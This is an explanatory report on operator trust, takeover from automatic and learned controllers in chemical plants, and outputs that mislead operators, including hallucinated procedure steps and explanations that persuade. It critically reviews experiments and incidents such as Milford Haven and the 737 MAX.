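Operators may also fail to respond to correct alarms because they arrive too quickly. On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later a vessel overfilled, and hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people, none seriously. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. This was about 125 times the rate that the EEMUA guideline recommends for two operators in steady running.

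The base-rate calculation does not explain this failure, because most of the alarms were presumably correct in the narrow sense that a measurement had passed its limit. But a single disturbance can push dozens of measurements past their limits, so each further alarm adds little information and takes up time. The useful evidence was that liquid was flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. The investigators criticised the displays for giving no overview of the process. An overview might have let the operators see that more was going in than coming out.

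The refinery used conventional control equipment. An operator facing 275 alarms may overlook an important one. A learned alarm filter, one proposed remedy, might shorten the list to ten, but the operator then relies on the software not to remove anything important and has little chance of noticing if it does.

### Do people trust a machine less than a colleague?

Psychologists have long suspected that people expect machines to be perfect and therefore lose trust in them quickly after an error. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) tested this in three online experiments, one set in a simulated chemical plant. The 274 participants in that experiment judged from coloured images what percentage of a fictional mineral was reactive and whether its container was safe to store. Each received recommendations,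 supposedly from an experienced colleague, an AI based on neural networks or a conventional decision aid. The experimenters described each adviser as more than 90% reliable.

Participants judged ten containers each. Half of the participants received only correct recommendations. For the rest, the seventh recommendation was obviously wrong, giving 8% for an image that was 59% reactive.

On a scale of 0 to 100, average trust was 79 for the colleague and 67 for both the AI and the decision aid. Seeing the error lowered trust. In the two companion experiments, on loans and X-rays, participants forgave a colleague's error no more readily than a machine's. Participants therefore trusted the machines less at the start but did not lose trust in them faster, which contradicts the theory. They also underestimated how reliable their support was, putting it at 75% on average when it had been right in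 nine or all ten of the cases they saw.

The AI and the decision aid received almost the same ratings. If operators also see little difference between them, older findings on trust in conventional automation may apply to learned systems. But the experimenters wrote the recommendations themselves and only labelled them "AI", and a ten-minute task can't show how people respond to a system that retrains or takes unfamiliar actions.

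Many participants in the experiment underrated good advice, but there was also evidence of over-reliance. Of the 150 people who received the obviously wrong recommendation, 26 (17%) followed it exactly. The researchers excluded these 26 from the averages because they could not tell whether they had trusted the advice too much or had not been paying attention.

### Trust against self-confidence

An operator who distrusts a controller may still use it if running the process by hand looks worse. John Lee and Neville Moray studied this choice with a simulated pasteurisation plant that participants could run by hand or with automatic controllers. Lee reported four experiments in his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). Participants generally used automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own skill, and manual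 control when their confidence was greater. In a review of this research in *Understanding Is Key* (2018), Balfe, Sharples and Wilson note that participants used even unreliable automation when faults made the plant too difficult to run by hand.

Whether the operator should rely on the controller or take manual control depends on how well each would perform, and the operator can misjudge both. Suppose a controller keeps the product within specification 95% of the time and the operator manages 85%. An operator who correctly rates themselves at 85% but rates the controller at 75%, as participants in the chemical-plant experiment rated their support, will choose manual control and do worse. More accurate knowledge of the controller would correct the choice. Lower self-confidence would too, but the operator might then hesitate when manual control is necessary.

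Another result from a simulated pasteurisation plant has failed to replicate. Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray reported in 1996 that trust in automation rests first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, followed the same procedure with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of trust. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated experiments, lists the 2021 study as a failed replication. That study examined how trust develops and did not test the comparison between trust and self-confidence.

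### Overriding the system in daily work

The best field observations come from railways. British signallers supervise a program called Automatic Route Setting (ARS), which sets train routes from the timetable and determines which late train goes first. Engineers wrote its rules, so it is not a machine learning system. ARS does not show which route it will set next, and signallers often intervene before it acts.

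Balfe and colleagues watched 21 signallers in 24 sessions of 90 minutes and recorded their activity every five seconds. On average the signallers spent 9% of the time intervening, but individuals ranged from 1% to 19%. Signallers at the same workstation differed widely even though the timetable was the same, and one chose not to use the automation at all.

Signallers who intervened least trusted the program more and were more likely to say that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. In laboratory studies, reliability usually matters most for trust, but these signallers all worked with a highly reliable system and differed mainly in how well they felt they understood it. The comparison involved only five signallers who intervened a lot and eight who intervened little. It also does not show whether understanding reduces intervention or whether leaving the program alone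 makes people feel that they understand it.

The researchers classed interventions as disuse of the automation but did not score whether each one improved the traffic. A signaller may know about a delay that is missing from the program's data, in which case overriding the program is good supervision. The accounts of learned systems from Yokogawa and Evonik describe operators who approve recommendations or ask to stop the software, but do not include how many recommendations were rejected or how many of those rejections were right.

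Such a count would be difficult because nobody sees what a rejected recommendation would have done. Engineers would have to replay the situation on a simulator, and the software that was trained on that simulator might share its errors.

Overriding a system's recommendations improves accuracy only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. Suppose a system gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right, and the operator rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. That corrects 30 errors but discards about 48 correct recommendations, so the operator and the system together are right less often than the system alone. To match the accuracy of this system alone, the operator has to be 19 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice.

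This assumes that both mistakes are equally bad. If following a wrong recommendation is more than about 1.6 times as bad as rejecting a right one, the operator's overrides are worthwhile. In a plant where following wrong advice may lead to a runaway reaction and rejecting right advice wastes some steam, it can be safer for operators to override often, even if many of the overrides are mistaken.

Operators may also have motives unrelated to safety. Venger and Dozortsev argue that an operator who accepts correct advice shows that the AI was faster or cleverer, while one who accepts wrong advice or rejects correct advice looks incompetent. The operator looks good only by rejecting wrong advice. They did not test this argument on operators, but it suggests that how managers review decisions could influence how often operators reject good advice.

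### Conflict between operator and controller

In the cases so far, the operator made the final decision. When a controller acts directly on the process, an operator who disagrees with it can end up giving a valve commands that conflict with the controller's. Wen's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict*, treats such disagreement as a hazard in itself and divides it into three kinds.

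In the example reactor, an observation conflict occurs when the controller's sensor reads 80 °C and the operator's separate gauge reads 88 °C. In an interpretation conflict, both read 88 °C, but the controller responds as it would to an ordinary disturbance while the operator suspects that the new feed is the cause. An action conflict occurs when the operator opens the cooling valve and the controller closes it. One kind of conflict can lead to another. Wen's main case, for example, begins with a faulty sensor.

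The case is a simulated tank, one metre high, that separates oil from gas. A transmitter measures the oil level for the controller, while the operator reads a gauge on the tank. The level should be 0.50 m and normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.01 m. At 2,000 seconds the transmitter begins to show a rising level, although the operator sees it falling on the gauge. The controller reduces the valve opening and the operator increases it. At 2,500 seconds the valve breaks and opens fully, and 20 seconds later the tank overflows.

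Wen calculates the risk from the gap between the controller's reading and the operator's:

d = controller's reading − operator's reading

A conflict exists when the gap is larger than σ in either direction. For a positive gap in this tank, the formulas reduce to

P = (F(d) − 0.841) / 0.159

S = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/10)

R = P·S

F(d) is the probability that a normally distributed gap with standard deviation σ would be smaller than d. P is the conflict probability, S the severity and R the risk. Wen obtains these values:

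| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Probability P | Severity S | Risk R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,030 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 2,060 (alarm) | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2,080 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 2,500 (valve breaks) | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gaps appear to be rounded, since a gap of exactly 0.02 m would give a probability of 0.86.

The numbers in the last column are not risk in the sense used in probabilistic risk assessment. P rescales the gap to a number between 0 and 1 and contains no information about how often transmitters fail. S depends on P alone, so the severity would be the same whether the tank held water or a toxic liquid. The exponent of 1/10 comes from a value that Wen assumed. The risk at the time of the alarm would be about 0.75 with an exponent of 1/5 and about 0.29 with 1/20.

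The limit for declaring a conflict would also produce many false alarms. Under Wen's assumption about how the gap varies, the gap would exceed σ in 32% of readings when nothing is wrong. If one reading in 1,000 involved a real fault, about one conflict warning in 300 would be true. Wen concedes that the limit may be strict but considers the sensitivity useful for prediction. σ is also a doubtful choice because it describes how much the oil level itself varies. The operator and controller observe the same level, so its variation largely cancels out of the gap. The limit ought to depend on the measurement errors of the two instruments.

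Wen concludes that the risk rises too fast for an operator to respond effectively. In the simulation, however, 440 seconds pass between the alarm and the valve breaking. The index is close to its maximum after only 20 seconds, so it cannot show how the danger develops over the remaining seven minutes. The scenario specifies that the valve breaks, since the equations do not model valve wear. The simulation included no human operator or machine learning system. A PID controller represented the automation, and a simpler controller represented the operator.

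The simulation is more useful for showing how a conflict ends. In two earlier episodes, the operator flushes sand out of the transmitter or resets it, and the two level readings agree again. In the episode that ends in a spill, the operator works only on the valve. Displaying both readings side by side would direct the operator's attention to the transmitter.

Interpretation conflict is harder to measure because no instrument shows it. Wen, Amin and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Situation Awareness Conflict Risk between Human and AI*, represent the operator's and the AI's interpretations as lists of probabilities and calculate the distance between them. They analyse the moment a logic error begins in the controller, when the distance is 0.000023 on a scale that ends at 0.36. Their formulas still put the risk well above 0.5, the level at which they call for action. The result therefore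 depends largely on how they convert distance to risk. Here too, a PID controller stood in for the AI.

### The 737 MAX

In two well-documented accidents, pilots struggled against an automatic system for control of Boeing 737 MAX airliners. The aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. On both flights the sensor was wrong. The crew in Indonesia trimmed the nose back up more than 20 times, and each time MCAS pushed it down again.

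MCAS was programmed, not learned from data, so the accidents are evidence about the authority that designers give to software of either kind. When the pilots used the trim switches, MCAS paused, then read the same faulty sensor and started again without checking whether they had been opposing it. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) overstates what MCAS could recognise when it cites the accidents as a case in which software treats a person's correction as an error and carries on with its fixed program.

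All three kinds of conflict were present. The sensor's reading did not match what the pilots could see of the aircraft's attitude, the Indonesian crew did not know that MCAS existed because Boeing had left it out of the manual, and the crew and MCAS moved the same control surface in opposite directions. In Wen's thesis, an action conflict occurs only if the controller has at least the same priority as the person. In most plants the controller has lower priority, because an operator can take control of a valve from the software by switching the loop to manual.

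The 737 MAX also had switches that cut off the automatic trim. The Ethiopian crew used them, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. The operator of the example reactor can end a contest over the cooling valve by switching off the controller, but must first recognise that the controller is the cause, and must afterwards control the temperature by hand.

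## Taking over when the learned system fails

A takeover is the operator's move from supervising a process to controlling it by hand. It can fail even if the operator is alert and acts correctly. In the example reactor, the operator can switch off the controller in a second, but controlling the temperature by hand is much harder because the operator has to work out what the reactor is doing while the temperature is still rising.

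### The time a takeover needs

The operator has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose the cause, decide what to do and act. After that, the process needs time to respond. The time margin is whatever remains:

margin = time until the limit − (notice + diagnose + decide + act + process response)

If the margin is negative, the operator is too late even without having made a mistake.

In the example reactor, 15 minutes pass between the alarm and the shutdown limit, and extra cooling takes five minutes to work. Suppose the operator needs one minute to notice the alarm, four to trace it to the cooling, one to decide, and one to switch off the controller and open the valve. Together with the five minutes for cooling, this takes 12 minutes, leaving a margin of three. People differ in speed, so some operators would still be too late. Analysts take the available time into account when they estimate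 the probability of operator error.

### How a controller can hide a growing fault

A controller can use up the operator's options before any alarm sounds. Suppose the reactor's cooling-water pump is failing and loses 5% of its original capacity every hour. The controller opens the cooling valve further to make up for the loss. If the valve is normally half open and the flow is proportional to the opening, then

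valve opening = 50% / share of pump capacity remaining

After four hours the pump has 80% of its capacity and the valve is 62.5% open. After eight hours the pump is at 60% and the valve is 83% open. After ten hours the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate. The temperature, which has stayed at 80 °C until now, begins to rise, slowly at first. By the time the alarm sounds, it is rising by one degree a minute.

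If the valve had stayed half open, the temperature would have started to rise in the first hour, when the operator could still have opened the valve further. Now the operator has no extra cooling and needs time to find out why. The remaining option is to stop the feed, which reduces production and works more slowly because the liquid already in the vessel keeps reacting.

| Minutes needed after the alarm | Cooling still in reserve | Valve already fully open |
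|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnose | 4 | 6 |
| Decide | 1 | 2 |
| Act | 1 | 1 |
| Process response | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 12 | 18 |
| Margin, with 15 minutes available | 3 | −3 |

The shutdown system has also lost some of its effect, because the cooling valve is already open.

A PID controller would hide the fault in the same way. The valve position was on the screen for all ten hours, and an operator who expected it to be near 50% might have noticed the change. But if a learned controller often moves the valve in unfamiliar ways, the operator has less reason to find 83% strange.

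In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a failure by counteracting its effects until they are beyond control. Two years later, an engine lost power on a China Airlines Boeing 747 over the Pacific. The autopilot kept the wings nearly level by steering harder and harder against the uneven thrust. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered control.

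### Losing track of the process

Situation awareness means knowing the state of the process, what that state means and where the process is heading. Someone controlling a process by hand gains much of this knowledge from the work, because each adjustment shows how the process responds. Someone who only supervises has to get it from the screen, and may check the screen less often after months without a problem. Bainbridge noted that process operators used to come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, whereas the operator of the example reactor has ten minutes at most.

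In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had participants make navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies rules written by people. When the system failed, participants who had worked with full automation took longer to decide by themselves than those who had worked by hand. The full-automation group had perceived the information about as well but understood it less. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to participants passively receiving information instead of actively processing it. The loss was smaller when the system left part of the decision to the person.

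The experiment suggests that an operator who watches the reactor's screen attentively may still be slow to take over. However, the task was short and simple, so the size of the delay does not apply to a control room.

### Losing practised skill

Bainbridge's second concern was that people lose skills they do not use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automatic system may no longer be skilled at running the process by hand. She also noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand before, while their successors have not. At Yokkaichi, the operators who first supervised the learned controller had previously set the same two valves themselves. People hired since 2023 may have done so only in training.

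The more reliable the system, the less practice operators get at taking over from it. If a controller fails once in 100,000 hours and five operators share the shifts equally, each would face a real failure about once in 57 years. Most would retire without ever having to take over. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

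Some skills last longer than others without practice. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. If the same is true in a plant, an operator will probably remember how to move a valve but may struggle to judge which valve to move and how far.

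### Does more automation make takeovers worse?

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments. They ranked the systems by degree of automation, which rises as a system takes over more of the work of gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. With more automation, people generally performed better while the system worked, but they had poorer situation awareness and performed worse after it failed. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

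The harm was most likely when automation moved from interpreting information to choosing actions. In the example reactor, replacing the fault detector with an adviser would therefore make takeovers riskier than improving the detector would. The experiments in the analysis studied conventional or simulated automation, and many used students and simple tasks.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that such results apply to real control rooms. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports their experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a realistic simulator of a whole plant, in which the predicted trade-off did not appear. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the lumberjack effect.

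The disagreement matters because licensed operators' long training, written procedures and colleagues could protect them when automation fails. But few such operators are available for experiments, and a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. It therefore seems unsafe either to apply the laboratory average directly to a control room or to assume that experienced crews are immune.

### An experiment with plant upsets

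Researchers at the Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and partner organisations studied takeovers in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and their average age was 25. Each trained for an hour and then had an hour to deal with three upsets in which part of the plant's automatic control or equipment failed.

| Upset | What fails | What the participant must do |
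|---|---|---|
| Easy | Automatic pressure control of the methanol tank | Set the nitrogen flow by hand to keep up the pressure |
| Medium | The tank's main nitrogen supply | Switch to a slow-starting backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime |
| Hard | Temperature control in the heat recovery section, with a flood of alarms | Call the supervisor, then keep the reactor from overheating until a field operator fixes the problem |

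The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 23. One group had an unsorted alarm list and paper procedures. Another had alarms sorted by priority and paper procedures. The other two had sorted alarms and on-screen procedures, and one of these also had an AI decision aid.

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes an aid that uses a probability model of the plant to identify the fault by comparing readings with their expected values. The model then predicts the next ten minutes in one-minute steps and selects the actions with the best expected outcome. It gives settings only as ranges, so a reinforcement-learning program chooses an exact value. In the easy upset, for example, the model gave a range of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour for the nitrogen flow, and the program chose 5.6. If the program's value falls outside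 the range, the aid displays only the range. Engineers built the main model from physical equations, so only the reinforcement-learning program is a learned system.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support in Control* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) treated the decision aid's recommendations as ideal and measured how far participants departed from them. Because the aid never failed, the experiment shows how people take over from failed conventional equipment with a working aid's help, but not how they would take over from a learned system that had gone wrong. It also tested novices for only two hours, so it cannot show how skill and reliance change over months of use or how an experienced crew would cope.

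### Faster responses, but no fewer failures

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared participants who had the aid with those who had only the on-screen procedures. The table gives the average time from the start of the fault until the participant switched the relevant control to manual.

| Upset | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 276 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Medium | 267 seconds | 63 seconds |
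| Hard | 190 seconds | 117 seconds |

The differences were statistically significant in the easy and medium upsets but not in the hard one. The aid could announce a fault before the first alarm, which shortened the time people needed to notice and diagnose it. But in the easy upset, the times with the aid had a standard deviation of 131 seconds, more than their average, so some participants must have reacted much later than others.

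Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, analysed data from 87 participants across all four groups. In the easy and medium upsets, the group with the aid recovered faster and had fewer alarms than the group with only on-screen procedures. In the medium upset, it also had less severe outcomes. But the share of participants who failed did not differ significantly between these two groups in any upset.

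The hard upset is the best test of whether the aid prevents failures, because many participants failed during it. Amazu and colleagues estimated the probability of success with a Bayesian network and a logistic regression, which gave conflicting results about the aid.

| Support in the hard upset | Success, Bayesian network | Success, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Unsorted alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
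| Sorted alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Sorted alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Sorted alarms, on-screen procedures, AI aid | 31% | 45% |

The logistic regression appears to treat the group number as a quantity, with a single coefficient for all four groups. This assumes that each step from the first group to the fourth changes the odds of success in the same direction, so the steady improvement in its column may come largely from that assumption. The Bayesian network doesn't impose such an order, but with about 21 people in each group, the gap between 36% and 31% amounts to one person. Neither model gives good evidence that the aid helped or harmed in the hard upset.

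Sorting the alarms may have helped more. Among participants with paper procedures, those with sorted alarms failed significantly less often in the hard upset than those without. This result is also uncertain, because the researchers made about 30 comparisons between these two groups and report no correction for this. One or two would probably look significant by chance.

The aid may have had little effect in the hard upset partly because its advice changed too quickly. Abbas and colleagues show that the recommended cooling temperature went up and down continually, and that participants strayed further from it than in the other upsets. Abbas and colleagues suggest either letting the software act alone in such cases or leaving the adjustment to the person. Full automation would remove the delay, but also the person's chance to stop a wrong action.

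### Errors at each step of the takeover

In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report that observers saw several participants miss the aid's suggestion at first. Others misread the name of an alarm and opened the wrong procedure. Some followed the right steps but saw no immediate effect, concluded that the steps were not working and tried something else. One participant clicked the emergency shutdown button by mistake when trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue.

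Many participants with the aid preferred the on-screen procedures and turned to the aid only when time was short. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted, became confused and stopped using the aid. In the hard upset, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the others, but none managed to.

These problems are easy to miss in the average times. They also suggest that an aid that helps operators notice a fault minutes sooner can slow their decision about what to do if they have to compare it with a second set of instructions. The researchers did not measure this delay separately.

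### Situation awareness and workload

The experiment measured situation awareness in two ways. After each upset, participants rated their own awareness in a questionnaire, and the ratings did not differ significantly between those with and without the aid. During the upset, an observer asked them what was happening, what they intended to do and what they expected next. Participants with the aid scored significantly lower on these questions, which Mietkiewicz and colleagues took as a possible sign of over-reliance.

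The comparison has a serious weakness, because the two groups answered different questions. Amazu and colleagues (2024) report that participants without the aid were asked which alarm they should check first and why, while those with the aid were asked what its suggestion was about. People with the aid also got their first question as early as the second minute, while many of the others got theirs around the sixth. The lower scores could therefore reflect a harder question or less time to understand the upset.

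Abbas and colleagues claim in their abstract that the aid increased situation awareness, but their results show that it was lower with the aid. They also found that participants who stayed closest to the aid's recommended values tended to score higher on the observer's questions. This does not fit the simple account that following advice makes people less aware, though more capable participants may just have done better at both.

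The evidence that the aid reduced workload is weaker than the summaries of the experiment suggest. Mietkiewicz and colleagues say that it noticeably reduced workload, but only frustration, one of the six parts of their workload questionnaire, was significantly lower. Mental demand, time pressure, effort and the overall score did not differ significantly. Average heart rate was lower with the aid, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

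### Predicting which operators will fail

If a plant's computers could predict from ordinary control-room records that an operator was about to fail, they could warn a supervisor in time. Amazu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such records are enough to make that prediction. Their data included the number of alarms, how many the participant acknowledged, how many plant diagrams they opened, and how long they took to respond.

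The Bayesian network classified 89.5% of cases correctly and identified 78% of the failures. The number of alarms and the difficulty of the upset were the best predictors. The time to the first control action had no predictive value in the final version of either model, although it was one of the measures the aid had affected most clearly. Reacting quickly evidently did not ensure that people then took the right actions.

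Most of the 89.5% accuracy could have been achieved without the behavioural data. Only 28% of the cases were failures, so always predicting success would have been right 72% of the time. Predicting failure in the hard upset and success in the other two would have been right about 82% of the time, judging by the success rates in the Bayesian network. The behavioural data therefore added only about seven percentage points.

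The best predictor may also be partly a result of the failure, because the researchers counted alarms over the whole upset and an overheating reactor sets off more of them. For the hard upset, they defined response time as how long the participant kept the temperature under control, which is close to the outcome. Researchers can use a model built on such measures to explain afterwards who failed, but a useful warning would have to rely on data available several minutes earlier.

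Abbas and colleagues came closer to real-time prediction with a hidden Markov model, which treats a sequence of observations as the product of a few unobserved states. Their model used the process readings, the alarms and the participant's actions to estimate the current state every second. One of its three states appeared in participants who failed the hard upset but not in those who succeeded, and the researchers report an accuracy of 95.8%.

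The paper does not describe testing the finished model on a separate group of participants, so the figure may show only how well the model fits the data used to build it. The paper also reports that the failure state appeared well in advance, but gives no average warning time. Without that time, readers cannot tell whether a supervisor could have noticed the warning, diagnosed the problem and acted before the reactor overheated.

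## Outputs that mislead the operator, by accident or by attack

An operator can watch the screen closely, have enough time to act and still do the wrong thing because the information on it is wrong. Conventional instruments cause this too, as at Buncefield, but the stuck gauge there at least showed a flat line while the tank was filling. A learned system's errors often look plausible because the numbers rise and fall as expected and the sentences are fluent. The operator needs evidence from outside the system to find such an error.

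### A virtual sensor outside its training range

Suppose engineers give the example reactor a virtual sensor that estimates how much heat the reaction releases, which no instrument measures directly. The true value doubles with every 10 °C:

heat = 100 kW · 2^((T − 80)/10)

The engineers fit their model to plant data between 76 and 84 °C. The curve is almost straight over that range, so a model that has learned the line 100 + 6.9·(T − 80) stays within 5% of the true value. Above 84 °C the model continues the line while the true curve bends upwards.

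| Temperature | Actual heat | Virtual sensor | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 100 kW | 100 kW | none |
| 84 °C | 132 kW | 128 kW | 3% low |
| 90 °C | 200 kW | 169 kW | 16% low |
| 95 °C | 283 kW | 204 kW | 28% low |

If the jacket can remove at most 250 kW, an operator who looks at the screen when the alarm sounds at 95 °C sees 46 kW of spare cooling, but the reactor is 33 kW short. The estimate has risen smoothly, and nothing on the screen shows that the training data ended at 84 °C. A model built from decision trees would go wrong differently, typically levelling off near the highest value in its training data.

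The operator can detect the error from the jacket's instruments. Water flowing through the jacket at 5 litres a second and warming by 12 °C carries away about 250 kW. If the reaction released only 204 kW, the reactor would be cooling down, so a rising temperature shows that the 204 kW estimate is too low. This check works only if the thermometer and the flow meter are accurate.

### Confidence that stays high

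Some systems display a confidence figure with each output, and a busy operator may sensibly check only the outputs with low confidence. This works if the figure is calibrated, meaning outputs marked 95% are right 95% of the time. Engineers can test calibration only on the data they have, and it can fail when new data differ from those data (distribution shift).

A detector that chooses between "normal" and "fault" often computes a score z for its choice and converts it into a confidence:

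confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The score grows with the input's distance from the model's boundary between the two classes. A score of 3 gives a confidence of 95%, and a score of 6 gives 99.8%. Readings unlike anything in the training data may also lie far from the boundary, so the model can assign them its highest confidence.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues compared several ways of estimating a model's confidence. All of them became less well calibrated as the test data moved away from the training data, and good calibration on familiar data did not guarantee good calibration on shifted data. They tested on images, text and advertising records rather than process measurements, but the mechanism is general.

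The operator of the example reactor may therefore still see 95% beside every output after the new feed arrives. Laboratory samples would show quite quickly that this figure is wrong. If it were correct, only about one in 1,000 sets of ten outputs would contain four or more wrong ones.

### A missing alarm and an invented instruction

An alarm filter can mislead operators by hiding a real alarm. Suppose engineers train a filter on records of which alarms operators acted on. The alarm for low cooling flow was false 49 times out of 50, so operators learned to ignore it. A filter that always hides this alarm is right 98% of the time, but it also hides the one real alarm. The operator cannot tell from the filtered list that an alarm is missing. The full alarm list would show it, and a trend plot of the cooling flow, which doesn't pass through the filter, would show the low flow.

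A language-model assistant can mislead an operator by adding a step that doesn't belong in the procedure. For example, an operator asks how to restart the cooling after a pump failure and gets six steps, five of which come from the plant's procedure. The sixth, to open a bypass valve first, is either invented or taken from the procedure for another unit, and it reads just like the others. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the rest, a 20-step answer has an 18% chance of containing at least one error.

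The operator can check the approved procedure to see whether the assistant invented a step, and the piping diagram to see whether the valve exists. This is faster when the assistant cites its documents, as Atomic Canyon's does. But a citation may point to a real document that does not contain the step, so the operator has to open it and read the passage, and there is little time for that during a disturbance.

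In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight American and foreign partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, meaning the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Their reason is that the models can fabricate plausible but false answers. The harder case is an operator who reads one of those answers and then makes the safety decision personally.

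### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

A common remedy is to have the system explain its outputs so that the operator can tell good ones from bad, but explanations can also make outputs more convincing whether or not they are correct. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) at the French grid operator RTE warned that persuasive recommendations could lead control-room staff to rely too heavily on an assistant and gradually lose their expertise.

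The best result in favour of explanations comes from a factory study, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Siemens workers inspected 200 pictures of electronic products for defects. All of them saw a quality score from 0 to 100, given to each picture by a learned model, and had a picture of a faultless product for comparison. Some also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking where the model located the defect.

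Workers with heatmaps found 93% of the defective products, compared with 82% for workers who saw only the score. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on defective and faultless products, was 96.3%, compared with 88.6%. The model alone reached 95.6%, so workers who saw only the score did worse than the model, while those with heatmaps did slightly better. Workers with heatmaps took about five seconds per picture, no longer than the others.

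The same researchers gave 113 US radiologists 50 chest X-rays each. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but radiologists who saw them overruled fewer of the model's errors than those who did not.

The table compares how both professions responded to the model's outputs.

| Participants | Followed correct outputs, without and with explanations | Rejected wrong outputs, without and with explanations |
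|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 93.5% → 98.6% | 86.4% → 96.9% |
| Radiologists | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |

Explanations made both groups follow correct outputs more often, but only the factory workers became better at rejecting wrong ones. The factory figure is less reliable than it looks because the model alone was wrong on at most about 14 of the 200 pictures. Senoner and colleagues do not report whether the radiologists' seven-point drop was statistically significant.

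Whether explanations did the radiologists more good than harm depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a model is right 80% of the time and explanations change people's responses as much as they changed the radiologists', then in 100 cases people would follow about 7.8 more correct outputs and accept about 1.4 more wrong ones. That is an improvement unless accepting a wrong output is more than about 5.6 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, which it could easily be in a chemical plant.

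A third experiment also found that fuller advice can persuade people without helping them spot errors. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from a model that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw the model's output for each source, a written explanation, or both. Seeing the separate outputs made people follow the advice more often whether it was right or wrong, and written explanations increased this further.

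### What separates the two cases

The most likely reason the results differed is that people could check the explanation more easily in some experiments than in others. A heatmap on a circuit board marks a spot where a component is either present or missing, and people can confirm which by looking at the reference picture. A shadow on an X-ray is more ambiguous, and a car's correct price cannot be read from a photograph. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's ability to verify a claim predicted their reliance better than the presence of an explanation did. The three experiments also differed in profession, stakes and model accuracy, so they do not isolate the effect of being able to check.

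Operators who are able to check a system's output can still be misled if its explanation directs them to the wrong place. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023), participants looked for faulty bars in pictures from a simulated chocolate factory. Anyone who looked at a faulty bar could recognise the fault fairly easily, and highlights helped when they marked the real fault. In some pictures, however, the system correctly reported a fault but highlighted an intact bar. Participants then spent less time searching the rest of the picture, as eye tracking showed, and more often missed the real fault and rejected the system's correct output.

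Müller and colleagues also review earlier work on visual cues, which found that the most effective cues are also the riskiest. When researchers marked suspected tumours with a complete circle, readers became better at finding tumours inside it and worse at finding those outside it.

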